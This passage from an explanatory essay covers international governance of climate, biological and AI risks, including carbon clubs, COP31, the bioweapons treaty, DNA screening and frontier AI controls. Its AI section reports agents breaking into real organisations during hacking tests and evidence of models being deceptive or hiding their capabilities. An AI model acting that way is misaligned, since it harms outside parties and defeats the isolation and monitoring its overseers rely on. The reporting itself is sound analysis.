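### Carbon clubs and the EU border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed making it expensive for countries to stay out of a climate agreement. Members of his club would set a common minimum carbon price and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. He tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions, each of which joined only if it gained by joining.

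Without a tariff, no stable club formed. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the gains from full cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to keep every region in the club.

A simplified case shows why the higher price fails. Suppose a country sells goods worth $200 billion a year to the club, and its exporters bear the whole cost of a 3% tariff, or $6 billion. At a carbon price of $25, the country would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes at an average cost of $12.50 a tonne, or $1.25 billion in total. Doubling the price doubles both the tonnes cut and the average cost, so the total rises to $5 billion at $50 and $20 billion at $100. The country would join at $25 or $50, but at $100 it would rather pay the tariff, unless the club raised it to 10%.

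Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs, which seems optimistic after recent trade wars. A uniform tariff would be simple to administer, because customs officers would need to know only where a shipment came from, but it would conflict with existing trade law.

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is narrower, covering only iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, at the price European factories pay for permits. Accredited verifiers check foreign producers' emissions figures, and importers without verified figures must use default values, which are usually less favourable. An importer that surrenders too few certificates pays a fine for each tonne not covered and still has to buy the missing certificates.

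The charge starts low because the EU still gives its own factories many permits free. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU's benchmark for such steel is 1.4 tonnes, and a permit costs €75. In 2026, the importer may deduct 97.5% of the benchmark, which leaves 0.635 tonnes and a charge of about €48. By 2034, when the free permits end, the charge would be €150. The importer deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, which gives the producer's government a reason to set its own carbon price and keep the revenue.

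It is too early to measure an effect on emissions, since importers will buy the first certificates only in 2027. Turkey, India and Brazil are building carbon markets, probably in part because of the charge. But the pressure is weaker than in Nordhaus's club, because a country that sells Europe mainly clothes or software pays nothing. Many developing countries object that the charge makes their producers pay for a problem that richer countries largely caused.

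### How governments come to accept the science

These agreements work only if governments don't dispute the basic facts at every meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies founded in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments approve the outline of each report. Scientists then write drafts and answer thousands of comments from outside experts and governments. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

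IPCC authors may refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't insert one that the evidence doesn't support. A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dispute later in a negotiation, though it may still decline to act on it. In 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented a climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5°C that governments had approved two months earlier.

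The procedure is slow. The panel's sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023, and its volume on physical science considered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. Papers accepted later can be considered only in the next such volume. Governments have not agreed on a date for the next assessment. Lebanon 24's Arabic news report *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية* notes concern that the assessment may come too late for the Paris members' review of progress in 2028.

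Consensus also affects how the panel handles extreme outcomes, as its sea-level estimates illustrate. In 2007, it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded a possible acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors did not think the models could estimate it reliably. The summary stated the omission, but a hurried reader could take 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2021, the panel added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 with very high emissions, and labelled this statement "low confidence". The panel can therefore report extremes under its present rules, provided its authors are willing to describe outcomes whose probability they cannot estimate.

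### The court, the American withdrawal and COP31

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that made the Paris pledges look less voluntary. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that a state must prepare its pledge with due diligence, and that the pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and be able to contribute to the 1.5°C goal. They also found that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states in general, gives all states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

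A state that breaches these duties, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuel production without due care, may have to stop the wrongful conduct and pay compensation. A claimant would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its losses, which is difficult when almost every country has contributed to the warming. The opinion is not binding, and its practical effect will probably come through national courts, where citizens can cite it against their own governments.

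The finding on customary law matters most for the United States, which has been leaving the treaties. Its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention and the IPCC. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect at least a year after formal notice, so the United States could not legally be out before January 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave a treaty that the Senate approved and whether a successor could rejoin without another Senate vote. A state outside the convention could not rejoin the Paris Agreement. Other members cannot penalize the United States for withdrawing, and it faces no penalty from a carbon club.

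The 2026 UN climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days past its scheduled end on 20 November and ended without its main political text, the Antalya Pact. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the last draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, although all members had agreed at COP28 in Dubai to move away from them. It did mention carbon capture and storage, which critics feared would be used to excuse continued fossil fuel production. The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to the draft.

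Accounts differ on who was to blame. Writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU for threatening to walk out over fossil fuels when many poorer states would have accepted a flawed text. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to trade provisions. The EU said the final text ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier promises. The EU's border charge gave it a commercial interest in the trade provisions, but this cannot explain why small island states objected.

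Much routine work went ahead. The presidency counted 36 agreed agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reported 46 decisions, presumably because one item can produce several. Members extended a programme for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels, and settled a long dispute by moving the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. They did not agree on a baseline for the earlier promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, so the target amount remains undefined.

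More important for emissions, members also failed to agree on their programme for faster cuts, on guidance for the content of pledges, and on how the convention takes decisions. Chatterjee and Kung note that these items pass automatically to the next session, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The convention's members have never adopted a general voting rule, so a few determined states can block a decision. Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds majority could have moved a deadline over the same objections.

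### Whether Paris has failed

The agreement has failed to meet its aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) blames the climate conferences for not agreeing on effective measures and describes the situation as worse than five years ago. But the warming projection it cites has improved slightly. In 2021, UNEP expected 2.2°C of warming if states kept their net-zero promises, and it now expects 2.1°C. The situation has worsened mainly because less time is left, since emissions have stayed high and the carbon budget has shrunk.

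The defence of the Paris Agreement is that expected warming has fallen since 2015. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this and in the growth of renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). How far expected warming has fallen depends on the starting point. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, gives 3°C to 3.5°C for the time of the Paris summit. The 4°C figure mentioned earlier is also common. Expected warming under current policies is now 2.8°C, so the improvement could be anywhere from 0.2°C to 1.2°C.

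UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered projected warming under current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C the year before. A third of that year's overall drop came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's director still said the new national plans "barely move the needle", Carbon Brief reported.

Cheaper technology accounts for much of the real improvement, and a good part of it came before the Paris Agreement. The cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015, after Germany subsidised demand and Chinese companies learned to make panels cheaply. It kept falling afterwards, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Between 2017 and 2019, while the first Trump administration was preparing to leave the agreement, American coal power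 shrank by about a fifth, mainly because gas, wind and solar were cheaper.

The effects of policy and technology are hard to separate because each has helped the other. Subsidies made solar cheap, which made ambitious policies easier to pass. A 2024 *Science* study of 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply after governments acted. This is good evidence that policy can work, but most of the policies had no such visible effect, and the study did not test whether governments adopted them because of the Paris Agreement.

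The agreement's clearest influence is on targets. The Paris conference asked the IPCC for its report on 1.5°C, and the report's finding that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 became the model for national promises. If states kept those promises along with their shorter-term pledges, expected warming would be 0.7°C lower than under current policies. The shorter-term pledges alone would lower it by only 0.2°C. The agreement has probably contributed a minor share of the improvement so far, though no one can know what would have happened without it. Most of its possible effect still depends on states keeping promises that no one can enforce.

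Cheap clean energy makes a treaty less necessary wherever a country saves money by switching. It does not help remove carbon dioxide already in the air. Unlike a solar farm, which sells electricity, a machine that removes carbon produces little that anyone would buy for its own sake. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, removing the 320 billion tonnes mentioned earlier would cost $32 trillion, and governments have not agreed on who would pay.

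## Preventing the release of dangerous organisms

A disease outbreak can be much harder to trace than the illegal CFC-11 emissions were. Investigators may be unable to tell whether it began in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. When more than 700 people in the Oregon town of The Dalles got food poisoning in 1984, health officials suspected careless restaurant workers. A year later, police learned that members of a religious commune had contaminated salad bars as part of a plan to swing a county election.

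Governments can also use the uncertainty to hide an accident. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found the cases in a line downwind of a military plant. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data. Those responsible for a release have less reason to fear blame if nobody can prove where it started.

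Almost everything a biological weapons programme needs also has a lawful use. Drug companies grow microbes in the same kinds of tank that a weapons maker would want, so an inspector who finds such equipment learns little about its owner's intentions. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US standards agency, describes synthetic DNA as fundamental to American biotechnology but open to accidental or deliberate misuse.

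A very small group can do serious harm, though not easily. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory had sent the letters, although an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and it turned to nerve gas.

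Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the anthrax letters mainly harmed people exposed to contaminated mail. A contagious organism can keep spreading from person to person. If each infected person infects two others every five days, one case leads to 1,024 new cases after 50 days and more than a million after 100 days. Immunity and caution slow this growth in practice, but the final toll still depends very little on how much of the organism escaped. A treaty that limited tonnage, as the ozone treaty does, would therefore offer no protection.

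### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as vaccine research. It also bans equipment for using them as weapons. Nearly every state has joined. Because the ban depends on purpose, not on a list of organisms, it covers organisms nobody had imagined when states first signed it in 1972. For the same reason, an inspector would have to identify a stock and also judge what it was for.

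Negotiators left inspectors out of the Biological Weapons Convention mainly because of the Cold War, as the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and many military planners thought the weapons too unpredictable to be of much use. A member that suspects a violation can ask the others for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, which only China supported.

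The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. A supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran much of the work, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

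That admission led members to negotiate a verification protocol from 1995. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received routine visits, and accepted investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose trade and defence secrets without catching cheats. The talks collapsed, and members have not negotiated a binding text on verification since.

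A calculation supports the first American objection. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, one of which makes weapons. They have a 90% chance of recognising that site, and they wrongly suspect 5% of the others. They would suspect about 51 sites, of which about 50 would be innocent. But inspectors can shorten such a list through repeat visits, interviews and records. In Iraq, UN inspectors compared import records with the government's account, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme that it had denied for four years. Those inspectors had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted, so the Iraqi case is better evidence for strong inspection than for the 2001 text.

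### Biological and chemical weapons compared

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The figures below are approximate.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 4 | 500 |
| Yearly budget | $2 million | More than €80 million |
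| Routine inspections | None | 200 industrial sites in a typical year |
| Inspection on suspicion | None | Any member can request one at short notice; three-quarters of the executive council would have to vote to stop it |
| Investigation of alleged use | The UN Secretary-General can send experts from a list | The OPCW sends its own investigators |

The biological support unit has gained one post since Rhodes and Kemp counted its staff in 2019. Member states are supposed to send it yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but only a little over half do, and the unit has no authority to check them.

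Part of the difference comes from the weapons themselves. Armies need chemical agents by the tonne, and inspectors can watch workers destroy them. By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. But a state that destroyed its stock of a biological agent under supervision could keep a small sample and grow more. A larger staff for the biological treaty could still at least compare declarations with published research and help members write their own laws, so the nature of the weapons does not explain why it has only four staff.

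Inspections have not stopped countries from cheating on the chemical weapons treaty either. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but OPCW investigators later established that it had kept using chemical weapons. No member has ever requested an inspection of another member it suspected of cheating, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Biological weapons inspectors would probably face the same political difficulties as well as the technical ones.

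### The talks in late 2026

In 2022, members of the biological treaty set up a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 meeting in Geneva. The group's draft would create two new bodies, one to review developments in science and the other to help members use biology for peaceful purposes. On verification, it would set up another working group, so even full agreement on the draft would not produce inspectors.

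The group decides by consensus. Most delegations support the general direction of the draft, but Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification, although President Trump had told the UN General Assembly eleven months earlier that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes a dispute over exports as one of the hardest to settle. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons.

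By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, but several delegations had refused in the formal session to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and all agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole text fails. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate expires. The results would go to a review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

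Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the half-century since the treaty came into force, though many commentators had feared they would, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It surely deserves some, because few governments now defend such weapons openly. But many armies also had little use for a weapon that might infect their own soldiers, and a small group that wants indiscriminate harm would not share that worry. The treaty obliges each member to stop such groups on its own territory, so in practice prevention depends on national rules for laboratories and suppliers.

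### Laboratory safety and the review of research

Laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy people, while level 4 requires sealed rooms, filtered air, and protective suits or closed cabinets. About 50 level-4 laboratories were operating worldwide in 2023. There are thousands of level-3 laboratories, which handle many organisms that are dangerous but less so than those at level 4.

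Serious accidents have happened even at respected institutions. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after health workers had contained the original epidemic.

Some research also raises the question of whether anyone should do it at all. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" work argued that it could show which wild viruses to watch. Critics replied that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to help prevent. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case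 review in 2017.

An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding again. The White House set out detailed rules in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released that July. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment.

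A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks and plan how to keep the work outside the banned category. An independent national body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

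The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no such concern, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If a laboratory that receives $1 million a year makes a false statement and has a 25% chance of being caught and losing five years of funding, its expected loss is $1.25 million, probably more than it would save by avoiding review. The threat does much less to prevent honest failures to foresee what an experiment will produce.

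*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that the earlier American rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones focus on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply but misses any dangerous organism that nobody has added to it. The new definition can cover such an organism, but reviewers may disagree about whether it includes an ordinary vaccine experiment. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the suspension of funding continues until the new system is running.

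The policy is enforced through federal funding, so its reach is limited. Institutions that receive federal funding must also report their privately funded research of the kind the policy covers, but laboratories that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledged in the policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation.

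### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the matching DNA by post. To screen an order, the company compares it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening began as self-regulation. In 2009, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports.

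The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an executive order in May 2025 overturned that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. The White House missed the order's deadline for a replacement by 15 months.

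The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening software, including by trying to fool it. Machines that print DNA in a customer's laboratory must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

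In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity, set out their goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these rates held independently, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being detected. A buyer who tried three times would have about a 2% chance of escaping detection every time. The chance of detection would fall sharply if the buyer knew which suppliers do not screen, so the goals also include keeping that information hard to find. Another goal is to keep DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

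The new American policy does not cover private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can save money by not screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Competing AI firms face the same problem with safety tests. A rule requiring every supplier to screen would remove the advantage of not screening, which helps explain why major American synthesis companies support one.

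In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the whole American market. The House has a similar bill. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again unless Congress acts very soon.

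In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union, but the European Parliament and member governments must still approve it. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The table shows how the main controls differ in legal force.

| Control | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
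| Laboratory safety | Law for listed organisms, with registration, staff checks and inspections; otherwise mostly guidance and funding conditions | Law on protecting workers and containing genetically modified microbes | Law on protecting workers and containing genetically modified microbes |
| Review of research that could make organisms more dangerous | Condition of federal funding, under new rules from July 2026 | Ethics review for EU-funded projects; national rules vary | Checks by research funders, alongside laboratory safety law |
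| DNA screening | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027; wider bills pending | Compulsory under the law proposed in December 2025 | Voluntary guidance from October 2024 |

Rules in one large market can influence suppliers elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. The EU's carbon border charge puts similar pressure on foreign steelmakers. But this pressure doesn't affect suppliers with no American customers, and a malicious buyer would look for one of those.

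Screening also needs continual maintenance. Hindustan Times describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The software's developers released fixes before the study was published. If a government certified a screening system once and then cut the budget for testing it, the system would soon be outdated.

### Mirror life

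Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth consistently uses the same form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and scientists think doing so would take at least another decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying. They feared that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

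Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror cells. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that work after considering the dangers. Until then, mirror bacteria had been an unseen risk in the classification described earlier, because the few people working towards them had not recognised the harm. The danger became clear only after experts in immunology, ecology and other fields combined their knowledge, which suggests that a review by specialists in a single field could easily have missed it.

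Researchers and policymakers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. About 19 months after a journal published the warning, the United States, which has the largest research system, barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Its July 2026 policy counts this work as dangerous gain-of-function research. The rule does not bind private or foreign laboratories, and no treaty mentions mirror life by name.

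Restraint required unusually little sacrifice because few people were doing the work, no company depended on it, and its possible benefits were remote. Mirror-image molecules are more useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they might make long-lasting drugs. Scientists can develop these molecules without making a living mirror organism, but they disagree about how close research should be allowed to come to making one. The agreement will be harder to maintain if the remaining steps become easy or a commercial use appears.

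### Where biology resembles climate

Controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers affect perhaps a few thousand organisations and cost far less in total than replacing power stations and vehicles, so the usual contrast between biology and climate is right in this respect.

Competition and tight budgets still weaken these controls. A research team that waits three months for a safety review may see a rival publish first. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, which a publicly funded institute shared with a vaccine company. Investigators found leaking drains that the two organisations and the government had discussed replacing for years without agreeing on who should pay. The outbreak cost around £150 million. More than 10,000 people in China caught brucellosis after a 2019 leak from a Lanzhou vaccine factory that had used expired disinfectant.

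Preventing leaks from laboratories requires money for work such as replacing drains, as well as rules. In June 2025, after years of warnings about ageing buildings at its main animal disease laboratory in Weybridge, the British government committed £1 billion to a new National Biosecurity Centre there. Such spending is easy to postpone because an old building may go many years without an accident.

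Farming and land use create risks that laboratory rules cannot address. In Malaysia in the 1990s, farmers planted fruit trees beside large pig farms. Bats came for the fruit and passed the Nipah virus to the pigs, which infected farm workers. More than 100 people died, and the authorities killed about a million pigs. The farmers were lawfully combining two businesses to earn more from the same land and did not know the danger, so this was closer to a latent risk than to an accident. Now that scientists understand such spillovers, continuing to clear forests and crowd animals together is more like a commons risk.

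Reducing the risk that diseases spread from animals to people means changing the incomes of farmers, loggers and traders in many countries, as climate policy does. The Pandemic Agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 calls for such prevention but leaves most of the choices to governments. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Andrew Dobson and colleagues estimated that reducing deforestation, better controlling the wildlife trade and monitoring disease would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year worldwide. They estimated that the benefit of keeping the surviving forests' carbon out of the air would offset about $4 billion of that.

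## Governing AI while a few companies and states compete

A handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. A regulator can therefore identify the organisations to watch, which is impossible with the farmers and loggers whose work can expose people to new viruses. But these companies compete fiercely, their governments see military value in AI, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

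### Chips that inspectors can count

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means officials can find a large data centre, deny chips to a company that breaks the rules, and estimate how many operations were used to train a model.

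Most of the proposed treaties would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of operations, but the thresholds differ enormously. The chip numbers in the table are based on 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a leading chip introduced in 2022.

| Training operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 1, in about a month |
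| 10²³ | Treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge | 32, in 90 days |
| 10²⁴ | Proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues | 320, in 90 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; proposal by the campaign group PauseAI | 3,200, in 90 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked; California's 2025 law | 32,000, in 90 days |

A cluster of 32,000 such chips would draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the building and its cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier knows who the customer is. But 32 chips fit in a single rack in an ordinary office. With a low threshold, regulators cover many more models but lose most of the visibility that makes computing power attractive to them.

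Thresholds also become outdated as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six, when thousands of organisations could afford it.

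Researchers also disagree about which operations to count. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on its main training run and 4 × 10²⁵ on later training that improves the model's reasoning. The total passes a limit of 10²⁶ only if the rule counts both stages. A company near the limit would have a reason to move work into whichever stage the rule left out.

### Models that anyone can copy

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could copy it over a fast office connection in under five hours. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't recall them afterwards. Running a copied model takes far less equipment than training one, so controls on chips work best before and during training.

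Regulators also lack a reliable way to measure danger. Companies and government institutes run evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model may also conceal what it can do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, has pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

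Because of this uncertainty, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe before they continue, as the builders of nuclear plants must. They concede that developers can't yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions, so a strict version of their rule would stop frontier development. If officials had to prove danger, they would often be too late. Scholefield and colleagues suggest safety cases, in which a developer sets out the hazards and presents evidence that it has kept the risk from each below an agreed level. This lets the evidence improve over time, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

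Private control makes that decision harder, because companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models and decide what outsiders may examine. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. States also have reason to keep foreign inspectors out of data centres they use for military work.

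### Misuse, unauthorised action and gradual loss of influence

Misuse can cause a catastrophe if AI gives dangerous skills to people who lack them. In Bostrom's example of a weapon that anyone could make, the danger rose with the number of people able to make it. A model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon would increase that number. Answering biology questions well does not prove that a model can do this, so the researcher Luca Righetti proposed trials that measure whether novices achieve more with AI than without it. Active Site, a research group, has run such a trial with models from mid-2025. Novices with AI were not significantly better at completing the main laboratory tasks than those with only ordinary internet access, but newer models are considerably stronger. A novice would also still need materials, so DNA screening can help against AI misuse even if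 the screeners have no access to the model.

AI systems can also do things their operators have not authorised. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were taking a hacking test that should have been isolated from real targets. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during badly configured tests.

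These incidents came nowhere near a global catastrophe, and the companies had asked the models to hack something, though not those targets. They are still good evidence that a capable system can get past the limits its developer meant to set, and can do so before the public has access to it. Checks on customers would not have helped. The relevant precautions are isolation, monitoring and a working way to shut a system down.

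Broader counts of AI incidents are harder to interpret. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts recorded incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a monitor that collects news reports, so they partly measure press attention.

The structural pathway does not require a malicious user or a disobedient system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, each institution could keep running with less regard for what people want. A government funded by automated firms might come to resemble one that is funded by oil and has little need to satisfy its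 citizens.

Each step could be voluntary. A company that kept slower human managers would lose business, and a minister who refused AI advice might lose to a rival who took it. Kulveit and colleagues also expected the changes to reinforce one another, because firms that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that favored automation. The argument is speculative, since people would keep their votes and property at first and could use AI to defend them. But it identifies a danger that a safety test on a single model would miss, because every model in the scenario may do exactly what its user asks.

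### Competition and promises to pause

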